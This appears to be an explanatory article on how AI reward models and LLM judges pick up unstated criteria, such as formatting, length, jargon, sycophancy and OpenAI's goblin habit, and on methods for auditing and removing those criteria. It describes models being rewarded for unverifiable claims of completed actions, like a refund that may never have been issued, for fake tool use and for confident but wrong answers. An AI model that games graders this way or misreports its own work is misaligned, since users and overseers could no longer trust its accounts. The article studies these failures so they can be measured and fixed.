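# How AI graders and reward models apply unstated criteria to partial or unverifiable evidence

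## What an AI grader sees and how it produces a score

An AI grader is a learned system that scores or ranks the output of another AI system. In evaluation, the scores help developers compare models or decide whether a new version improves on the last one. In training, the scores serve as the reward, and the model being trained shifts towards whatever scores well.

Some tasks don't need a learned grader. A short program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or run a test suite on a piece of code. Advice, reports and customer service can't be checked this way. Human graders can assess them, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree. Older automatic metrics need a fixed answer to compare against. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) describes how language models offered a way around both problems, because they can read an open-ended answer and grade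 it quickly.

Most AI grading uses either a reward model or an LLM judge. A reward model learns from people's preferences and gives each response a single number. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to give a verdict, usually against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant for a refund, and the assistant replies, "I checked your order and issued the refund." The developer's rubric consists only of the words "helpful", "accurate" and "concise". The grader receives the customer's message and the reply, but not the tool log, which records what the assistant looked up and what it sent to the payment system.

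### Reward models

A reward model is trained on comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, so each training example consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. In the usual design, as described in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developer adds a small layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number, the reward r.

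Training has to connect these numbers to the annotators' choices, and the standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as e^r, this becomes:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If responses A and B receive equal rewards, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is about 0.88. The loss on each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is about 0.31 if the annotator chose the response with the higher reward and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other, so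 training raises the rewards of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every score leaves each predicted preference unchanged. A reward of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

The formula also omits the annotator's reason for choosing. An annotator who chose a reply for its correct figures leaves the same record as one who chose it for its friendly tone. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference too, and keep only which response won. Meta's Llama 2 used a version of the loss with an extra margin for strong preferences, but the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing returns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, points out that annotators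 make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and in a particular culture. Two reasonable annotators may therefore choose differently.

In the refund example, the words "helpful, accurate, concise" may well have appeared in the annotators' guidelines, but the reward model never receives those words. It takes the customer's request and the reply as input and outputs a number.

### LLM judges

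An LLM judge receives whatever criteria somebody wrote down. You et al. express the judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item being evaluated, C is the context the developer supplies (the rubric, and perhaps a model answer or worked examples), and ŷ is the verdict. The evidence is whatever in x and C bears on whether x meets a criterion. A basic judge like this cannot look for more evidence, but it can draw on what it learned in training.

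The prompt for the AI judge in MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chat assistants, contains a user's question and two answers, with instructions for comparing them. The judge should consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and disregard the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. It writes a short explanation, then gives a verdict of A, B or a tie in a fixed format.

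A pointwise verdict, unlike the pairwise one above, grades a single response, typically from 1 to 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a minimal pointwise prompt as a baseline. It asks for the response's overall quality, from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent), and names no particular quality to judge. In a second baseline, the judge also gets a reference answer for comparison.

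A pairwise judge only has to pick the better of two responses, which it can do even when both are bad. A pointwise judge needs a standard for what counts as a 7, and the bare prompt doesn't provide one. But it gives each response its own score, which is convenient for training.

Rubrics range from a few words to a page. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, takes its terms from educational testing. A holistic rubric produces one overall score, while an analytic rubric has the judge score each criterion separately. A criterion can be binary (met or unmet), ordinal (ordered levels) or nominal (unordered categories). The software puts each criterion to the judge in a separate call, so that a good impression on one is less likely to affect the score on the next. It also lets the judge abstain by answering that it cannot assess a criterion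 from what it has.

Gunjal and colleagues give an example of a detailed rubric for a medical question, which asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severe metabolic acidosis should get in the first four hours. The rubric has seven items. The two "Essential" items are applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents in those four hours. Three are "Important", including one on explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. One is "Optional", and one is a "Pitfall" about the danger of overcorrection. A language model wrote this rubric from a reference answer, as it did for the roughly 20,000 other medical questions in the set.

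### From several criteria to one score

An aggregation rule combines the seven verdicts into a score. Gunjal and colleagues describe two ways of doing this.

In explicit aggregation the judge answers met or unmet for each criterion, and plain arithmetic does the rest:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is that criterion's weight. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall, and they reworded the pitfalls so that a response earns credit for avoiding them. In the bicarbonate example, the weights add up to 5.3. A response that meets every criterion except recommending the safe dose loses 1.0 and scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

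That may look generous, since the instructions for writing the medical rubrics describe an Essential item as one whose absence makes the response invalid, and here a response without it loses less than a fifth of the marks. But the weight that sets this trade-off is written down, so anyone who objects can find and change it.

In implicit aggregation, the judge combines the criteria into a score itself. The prompt contains the response and all the criteria with their labels, and the judge returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge is instructed to consider the rubric items holistically, giving a lower score to a response that violates several of them and a higher score to one that satisfies them all. The prompt doesn't specify how much lower the score should be, or whether a missing dose outweighs three missing explanations, so the judge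 decides the weighting, and nobody can tell afterwards what weights it used. Gunjal and colleagues leave the choice between this method and fixed weights to the practitioner, because fixed weights are easier to interpret but are hard to tune and can be brittle.

More recent systems vary the explicit version in ways that determine whether a partial answer earns partial credit or none. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the system combines the answers using fixed weights. The judge in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) has a third option, "part". For research reports, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has the judge score each criterion from 0 to 4, takes an average weighted by importance, and combines it with separate rewards for format, citations and tool use. The *Step-DeepResearch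 Technical Report* (2025) reduces three-way verdicts to two, on the principle of "no reward unless fully satisfied".

### Two gaps in the refund message

A three-word rubric is short but not unrealistic. One method in *Rubrics as Rewards* uses the same four generic criteria for every prompt, giving equal weight to whether the response is correct, complete, concise and useful in practice.

A second reply might also report that the assistant checked the order and issued the refund, then add the amount, the card it will go to, the usual waiting time and what to do if the money doesn't arrive. It would be more helpful than the first reply but less concise. If the two are equally accurate, the longer one wins when helpfulness counts double and loses when concision does. The criteria "helpful, accurate, concise" allow either weighting. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Rubrics Do Not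 Decide* that the winner can remain undecided even when the judge has scored every criterion exactly.

This is a gap in the criteria, and a grader that has to name a winner will fill it, perhaps with its own weighting. It may also use an unstated criterion, which is a feature, such as a warm tone, that changes the verdict even though it isn't in any instruction or rubric.

The other gap concerns the word "accurate". The reply says that the assistant checked the order and issued the refund, but the grader can't verify either claim from what it has received. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes between a transcript and an outcome. A booking agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

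The same guide sketches an evaluation for a refund request that combines a judge using a rubric with separate checks. The judge assesses empathy, clarity and whether the reply is based on the policy the agent looked up. The separate checks confirm that the refund has the status "processed" and that the agent called the tools for verifying identity and issuing refunds. Checking those calls requires the trajectory, which is the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. How graders treat an agent's own account of its work also depends heavily on whether they see the trajectory.

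Without any of this, a reward model computes its score from only the prompt and the response, so the same prompt and response get the same score whether or not any money moved. An LLM judge without the log has the same limitation, though its scores may vary randomly between runs.

With three equally weighted criteria, the score can depend heavily on whether the refund went out. If it did, the message plausibly meets all three and scores 1.0. If it didn't, the message is inaccurate and hardly helpful, so it meets only the concision criterion and scores 0.33. Abstention doesn't remove the difficulty, because the aggregation rule still has to determine how an abstention affects the score. If the judge passes the reply on helpfulness and concision but abstains on accuracy, Rao and Callison-Burch let the developer choose whether to skip the accuracy criterion, which gives a score of 1.0, or count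 it as zero, which gives 0.67.

The two gaps need different remedies, but they are easy to confuse because either one can produce a verdict that nobody can justify. A longer rubric could state exactly how many extra words a waiting time justifies, and the grader would still have no evidence of whether the refund happened. The tool log would show whether it did, but it wouldn't settle how to weigh helpfulness against concision.

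### From a score to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly writes responses, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, sample 16 responses to each prompt, have a judge score each one, and update the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

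The update depends on each response's advantage, which is how far its score lies above or below the average. GRPO takes the average over the responses to the same prompt. If that average is 0.6, the update makes a response that scored 0.9 more likely and one that scored 0.4 less likely. A reward model therefore doesn't need a meaningful zero point, because a constant added to all the scores disappears when the algorithm subtracts the average. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so that optimizing for reward doesn't degrade the model's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the trade-off as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of that distance. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it began.

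The reward normally covers the response as a whole, so training makes "I checked your order" and "issued the refund" more or less likely together, even if only one of them is true. If the judge writes an explanation, it is not used to calculate the update. A score of 0.9 therefore produces the same update whether the judge based it on a payment record or a guess.

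## How reward models learn criteria that nobody wrote down

A reward model learns only from annotators' choices, so training gives weight to any feature of the text that helps predict those choices, even if no annotator cared about it.

### A worked example with formatting

Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs of answers. Each pair contains a correct answer and a wrong one, and one of the two has headings and bullet points while the other is plain text. The annotators always choose the correct answer and ignore the layout. The correct answer happens to be the formatted one in 80 pairs and the plain one in the other 20.

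Suppose also that the reward model can detect formatting but can't tell whether an answer is correct. All it can learn from these pairs is a reward gap, g, which is the extra reward it gives an answer for being formatted. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability that an annotator picks the formatted answer is p = 1/(1 + e^−g), and the loss over all the pairs is:

loss = −80 ln p − 20 ln(1 − p)

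With no gap, p is 0.5 and the average loss per pair is 0.69. Widening the gap reduces the loss on the 80 pairs and increases it on the 20. The average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the predicted probability matches the observed share, so p = 0.8 and g = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. A gap of 3 would raise p to about 0.95, which is far too high given the 20 exceptions, and the average loss would be 0.65.

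When this reward model compares two equally correct answers, one formatted and one plain, it predicts that annotators will prefer the formatted one 80% of the time. These annotators don't care about formatting and would split evenly. The error is larger in use than 80% suggests, because the formatted answer scores 1.39 higher every time. It gets the same 1.39 bonus for formatting even when it is wrong and the plain answer is right.

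Correctness explained every choice in the data, but the reward model couldn't check correctness, so it learned to reward formatting, which it could see. The same thing could happen with the refund message. If assistants that really issue refunds tend to mention an amount and a date, a reward model can learn to reward amounts and dates. Training a model with those rewards would then favor messages that include these details, even when they are false.

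A more capable reward model reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the model detects correctness perfectly, and training starts with the weights on correctness and formatting both at zero. The first update moves each weight in proportion to how much more often its feature appears in chosen answers than in rejected ones. That difference is 100 − 0 = 100 for correctness and 80 − 20 = 60 for formatting, so formatting initially gains 60% as much weight. With further training, the weight on correctness keeps growing, while the weight on formatting levels off near ln 2, or 0.69. For two equally correct answers, the model would still predict that two in three annotators prefer the formatted one.

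*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) summarises a formal analysis of this effect in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. An irrelevant feature can gain weight because chosen answers contain more of it on average, as in the formatting example, or because it correlates with a feature that matters, even if chosen and rejected answers contain equal amounts of it on average. The remedy in that analysis is to add randomly labelled ties, which are pairs with the same content and different style. Adding 100 ties to the formatting data would give formatted answers 130 wins out of 200 and shrink the gap from 1.39 to 0.62. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) refines the method by choosing the ties that most affect the model's reliance on the irrelevant feature.

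### Preferences that annotators do have

Real annotators may well like formatting. If they had seen 100 pairs of equally correct answers and chosen the formatted one 80 times because it was easier to read, the reward model would have learned the same gap of 1.39. The criterion would still be unstated, but it would accurately reflect the annotators' preference. A developer who objected to it would be disagreeing with the annotators, and better training on the same labels wouldn't remove it.

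Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven public datasets for preferences without deciding beforehand which ones to test. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a text's numerical representation into a small number of recognisable features, on the differences between the two responses in each pair. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how strongly the feature predicted the annotators' choices, controlling for the difference in length.

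On LMArena, a site where members of the public compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. But in another dataset, HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. Developers often mix datasets like these, so a reward model may learn from annotators who disagree about refusals. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, safety on a standard test of reward models improved by 37% with no loss in general performance, so the aversion to refusals seems to have come from the votes themselves.

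These are still correlations, and the researchers point out that they can't tell whether a feature caused an annotator's choice. They add that a model can learn the feature either way. To separate the annotators' real preferences from coincidences in the data, researchers would have to change one feature, leave the rest alone and ask people to choose again.

### Changing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took answers to 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to contain more of the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

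Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. The researchers then measured each grader's skew, which is the share of pairs in which it favours the version with more of the feature, and its miscalibration, which is the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. A grader can match people on skew and still be badly miscalibrated. If people choose the longer answer in 30 pairs out of 100 and the grader chooses it in 30 other pairs, both have a skew of 30%, but they disagree on 60 pairs.

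The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, known as Skywork. Averaged over the features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, but the features differed a great deal:

- The reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Miscalibration was only about 15%, so this looks like a preference that the models learned faithfully.
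- They chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, against 33.7% for people.
- They chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, against 20.9% for people, and miscalibration was above 50%. Flipping a coin would have matched the majority more often.
- Vague answers won about 61% of the time, again with miscalibration above 50%.
- On sycophancy the models' skew was slightly below that of people, but they often disagreed about which sycophantic answers were better, and miscalibration was about 40%.

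Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

Some of this disagreement reflects uncertainty among the people. The researchers scored agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two-thirds for a split vote. The average for length was 0.719, which implies that the three judges were unanimous on only about one pair in six, and many of the split votes could easily have gone the other way. Agreement on vagueness was much higher, at 0.857, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge. The rewrites also didn't always isolate one feature. In one published example, the "longer" version of an answer about exercise adds a recommended duration and mentions cortisol, so it is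 also more informative.

### From training data to learned criteria

To find out where these preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. Annotators had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one contained jargon. By the same calculation as in the formatting example, a model that could detect only structure would fit a reward gap of 0.64, and one that could detect only jargon would fit a gap of 0.18.

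The jargon result resembles the formatting example. In the training data, answers with jargon won slightly more often than they lost, but people mostly rejected jargon when it was the main difference between two answers. Perhaps jargon in the training data tended to accompany expertise, which the annotators valued. The researchers suggest another possible reason, that people notice a feature more easily when little else differs. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

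This evidence that the training data caused the preferences is suggestive but indirect, since the researchers didn't train a reward model from scratch on balanced data. Instead, they fine-tuned existing reward models on pairs in which only the rejected answer had a given feature, such as jargon. To make these pairs, they took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. They used 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature and, for the structure and jargon features, mixed in some ordinary conversations.

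Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average distance between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The averages conceal large differences, shown here in percentage points:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
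| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Miscalibration clearly fell only for vagueness and jargon. It may have risen for structure and sycophancy, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection, because the models initially had no excess preference for either feature. Overcorrection is also possible in the formatting example. Adding 60 pairs in which the formatted answer loses would bring the reward gap to zero, but adding 100 would bring it to −0.41, so the model would penalise formatting. A developer therefore needs to know what people prefer before deciding how many pairs to add, if any.

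Correcting one feature of a model's answers can also change another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model, with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither change appeared in training without the penalty. The researchers connect this to the general problem that many different reward functions explain the same preference data, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't settle which one is right.

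### What the base model contributes

When preference data are consistent with several criteria, the language model from which a reward model is built can influence which one the reward model learns. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

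More generally, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, while Gemma-based models favored words about relationships. The researchers found the same split in the word probabilities of the original language models, before any preference training. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. One-word answers are very different from the responses that reward models usually score, so the size of the effect on ordinary grading is less certain. But the experiments show that a reward model can acquire a criterion that no annotator expressed, even unintentionally.

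### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how an unstated criterion affected a commercial product. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked OpenAI to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

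The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. This option added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to be playful and nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

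The prompt explained some of the whimsy, but mentions of the creatures had increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored outputs with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

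That percentage is a share of datasets. OpenAI didn't publish how much higher the scores were, or whether a reward model or an LLM judge produced them. The comparison also doesn't show whether the grader favoured the creatures themselves or a playful style in which they often appeared, much as formatting often accompanied correct answers in the example above. In either case, outputs with goblins earned more reward, and training made them more likely.

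Goblins also appeared for users who had never selected Nerdy, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without the prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Both kinds of output come from the same network, so an update that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

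OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through the training data. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so reinforcement learning makes goblins more common in the model's outputs. Developers then reuse some of those outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. A model trained on these examples can pick up the habit, and its own outputs may become examples in turn. The habit then no longer depends on the grader that first rewarded it. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

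OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction to the Codex prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

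OpenAI's account doesn't separate the spread caused by direct transfer between prompts from the spread caused by reused data. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler version in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They used supervised fine-tuning to train each of two small open models to mention goblins under a single system prompt, then tested it under others. Because the training involved no grader, the study can help explain how the habit spreads but not how it starts.

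How far the habit spread depended on the training prompt. When Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama model under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. When they trained it under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which is closer to Nerdy, the gap was about 62 percentage points, so the habit was largely confined to the training prompt. In general, a habit spread further when the training prompt produced internal states similar to those the model has with no system prompt.

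Earlier training also affected the average gap, which fell from 63.5 points to 4.8 when the researchers first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt and then trained the same habit under other prompts. This is at least compatible with OpenAI's loop, in which fine-tuning data had already made goblins part of the model's ordinary style. Mixing in the original model's own responses, sampled with no system prompt, had the opposite effect. In the Llama model trained as a helpful assistant, it cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5% to 5.4%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly to 64.7%.

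## Finding and removing a reward model's unwritten criteria

OpenAI's goblin audit compared outputs with and without words that people had already noticed. Most unstated criteria are harder to notice, so researchers have developed methods that propose criteria as well as test them. Other methods try to remove a criterion from a finished reward model.

### Searching for a matching rubric

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), OpenAI's method for translating a reward model into a written rubric. ARGO tries many rubrics on an LLM judge and searches for the one that brings the judge's preferences closest to the reward model's.

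For any pair of responses, the reward model's scores imply a probability p that the first response is better. The judge, using a candidate rubric, gives its own probability q. ARGO measures the mismatch with the KL divergence:

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose p is 0.8. The mismatch is zero if q is also 0.8, about 0.09 if q is 0.6, and 0.83 if q is 0.2. It is 0.14 if q is 0.95, even though the judge picks the same winner with more confidence. A good rubric therefore has to reproduce both which response the reward model prefers and how strongly it prefers it.

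ARGO searches for the rubric with reinforcement learning. A language model writes the rubrics, and each iteration has four steps:

1. The model writes a batch of candidate rubrics, each with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of training pairs, and ARGO averages its agreement with the reward model into one score per rubric.
3. An update makes the model more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
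4. ARGO rewrites the model's prompt to include feedback on which attempts worked.

The judge itself never changes during the search, so any lasting improvement in agreement has to come from the rubrics.

### What ARGO found

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models for chat. One was trained on data from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (Population A), and the other on data from experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies (Population B).

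One of the best rubrics for Population A starts with relevance to the request, followed by concrete deliverables such as code, lists and steps, which are "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Accuracy is fourth of eight categories. According to the rubric, the reward model also seems to favour responses that accept the user's premise and confirm the user's hints in a confident tone, and it may penalise refusing to guess. The researchers warn that training on such a reward could produce confident answers whose errors appear only on closer reading.

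The rubric for Population B puts more emphasis on giving exactly what the user asked for, with few extras, and on factual discipline. It also penalises "fake tool use", such as claiming "email sent". A more detailed rubric from early in the search caps the overall score at 3 if a response falsely claims to have just checked the latest data, but deducts little or nothing for an offer to look something up.

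Without the tool log, a reward model can't verify the message "I checked your order and issued the refund", so it can only penalise the wording. That might work well for a chatbot with no tools, since its claims to have sent an email are always false. But for an agent that can issue refunds, the same criterion could also penalise honest reports.

The two populations saw different prompts and responses, so the contrast between the rubrics doesn't come only from a difference in taste. But it shows how two reward models can share broad criteria, such as accuracy and helpfulness, and still resolve conflicts between those criteria differently.

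During the search, the rubrics for Population B became simpler. Early ones used caps and overrides, and later ones used percentage weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. The most accurate rubrics dropped most of these rules and left the judge to combine the criteria. This improved the match with the reward model, but a rubric that doesn't specify how to combine criteria doesn't show how heavily the reward model weighs accuracy against a concrete answer.

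ARGO also produced rubrics for a web-page reward model trained on people's comparisons of visual designs. These rubrics gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred a page with a stronger layout but broken buttons. It may have learned the raters' preferences quite accurately, since they had compared the pages' appearance, but it would still be a poor sole reward for training a model to build websites.

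### Predicting a choice and explaining it

At the end of the search for Population A, agreement on held-out pairs was about 76% for rubrics fitted to the reward model's scores and about 64% for rubrics fitted to people's original choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths over noise in those choices, which gives the search a cleaner target.

This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that the 76% rubrics describe people better. In the main results, accuracy means agreement with the reward model, which favors a rubric fitted to that model. If the researchers instead tested the other rubrics against people's choices, noise in those choices would have limited even a perfect rubric's score.

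An agreement of 76% also leaves about a quarter of the reward model's choices unexplained. Coin flips would agree half the time, so 76% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Some disagreements may be harmless because the reward model scored the two responses almost equally. Others may involve criteria that the rubric omits or that are hard to put into words.

A rubric may correctly predict a reward model's choices without identifying what caused them. In the earlier formatting example, the reward model couldn't detect correctness and always chose the formatted answer, which was correct in 80 pairs out of 100. The rubric "choose the correct answer" would therefore match 80 of its choices. A rubric that named formatting would match all 100, so a thorough search should eventually select it. But if the formatted answer had been correct in every pair, both rubrics would have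 matched every choice, and no search using only those pairs could have distinguished them.

### Testing explanations with edits

Editing an answer can help distinguish between the two explanations. Adding bullet points to a plain answer would raise that reward model's score by 1.39, while correcting a mistake without changing the layout would leave the score unchanged.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to compare two responses and explain why a reward model scored one higher. Each explanation briefly describes a single behaviour, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity". To test the explanation, another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the addition should raise the reward and the removal should lower it.

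The explainer first learns from examples written by GPT-4o. The researchers then train it with direct preference optimization, treating explanations that passed both edits as preferred and those that failed at least one as rejected. This raised the share of explanations that passed both edits for all three reward models in the study. On the reward model FsfairX, for example, the share rose from 32% to 48% for the smallest explainer.

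He and colleagues also measured how well the explanations predicted the reward model's choices. They gave a judge one explanation and asked which of two responses it fitted better, then checked whether the reward model had scored that response higher. After training, the explanations predicted the choice 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Only 38% to 48% of the explanations passed both edits.

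That gap is the difference between describing a preferred response and identifying what changes the reward model's score. Even the lower figure is less impressive than it looks, because a meaningless explanation would pass both edits 25% of the time if each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward and the two results were independent. The test also counts any change in the right direction, however small.

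In one published example, a reward model gave credit for step-by-step work that led to a wrong answer. The problem was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. One response worked through several steps to reach v = 24 and scored 4.8, while the other gave only v = 4 and scored 2.4. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the first response lowered its score by 3.6, and adding one to the second raised its score by 1.3.

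Edits can also give misleading results. Another explanation was that the reward model scored a response higher for inviting the user to specify which type of wave they meant. To add the invitation, the editor replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, and the reward rose from −4.2 to −1.7. The increase may have come from adding the invitation or from removing the question. Two LLM judges gave the edits average scores above 9 out of 10 for changing only what they should, so most may be more precise than this one. An explanation can also fail the test because the edit damaged the text.

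He and colleagues looked for harmful criteria in pairs where the reward model disagreed with people, keeping only explanations that passed both edit tests. From 50 pairs they identified six possible biases in one reward model, including padding, restating the user's context, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty, such as adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" to an estimate with no basis for the figure.

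They then fine-tuned the reward models on pairs in which only the rejected answer showed the bias, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done. On RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial features mislead a reward model, FsfairX improved from 70.2% to 77.8%. But an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so about 60% of the gain didn't depend on finding the biases. The targeted pairs mattered more on another test, JudgeBiasBench, where they raised accuracy from 62.6% to 70.4% and ordinary data raised it to only 65.1%.

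### Removing a direction from the reward model

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) edit the calculation a reward model uses to produce the reward, instead of fine-tuning the model on new examples. The model's internal state is a long list of numbers, h, and its final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers, w·h, plus a constant.

To find the part of h that represents hedging, the researchers took answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the same answers stated directly. They averaged the internal states for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then removed that direction from every internal state:

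h′ = h − (p·h)p

Suppose h has only two numbers, one for hedging and one for correctness, with weights of −4 and 3. A correct answer with a hedge has h = (1, 1) and scores −1. A wrong answer without a hedge has h = (0, 0) and scores higher, at 0. Removing the hedging direction changes the correct answer's h to (0, 1), so it scores 3 while the wrong answer still scores 0.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for five biases. Four of the models were recent and among the strongest available, and the fifth was an older model, DeBERTa.

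| Bias | Before the edit | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | DeBERTa favoured long correct answers, and several newer models penalised them | The gap between long and short answers shrank |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer included a hedge | The penalty shrank in all five models |
| Position | Preferences varied by 2% to 28% with the order of the options | The variation shrank significantly in three models |
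| Sycophancy | The models favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time | Less harmful agreement came at the cost of helpful agreement or other trade-offs |
| Model style | Rewards varied with how much a response resembled a particular language model's writing | The researchers argue that removing one direction cannot work |

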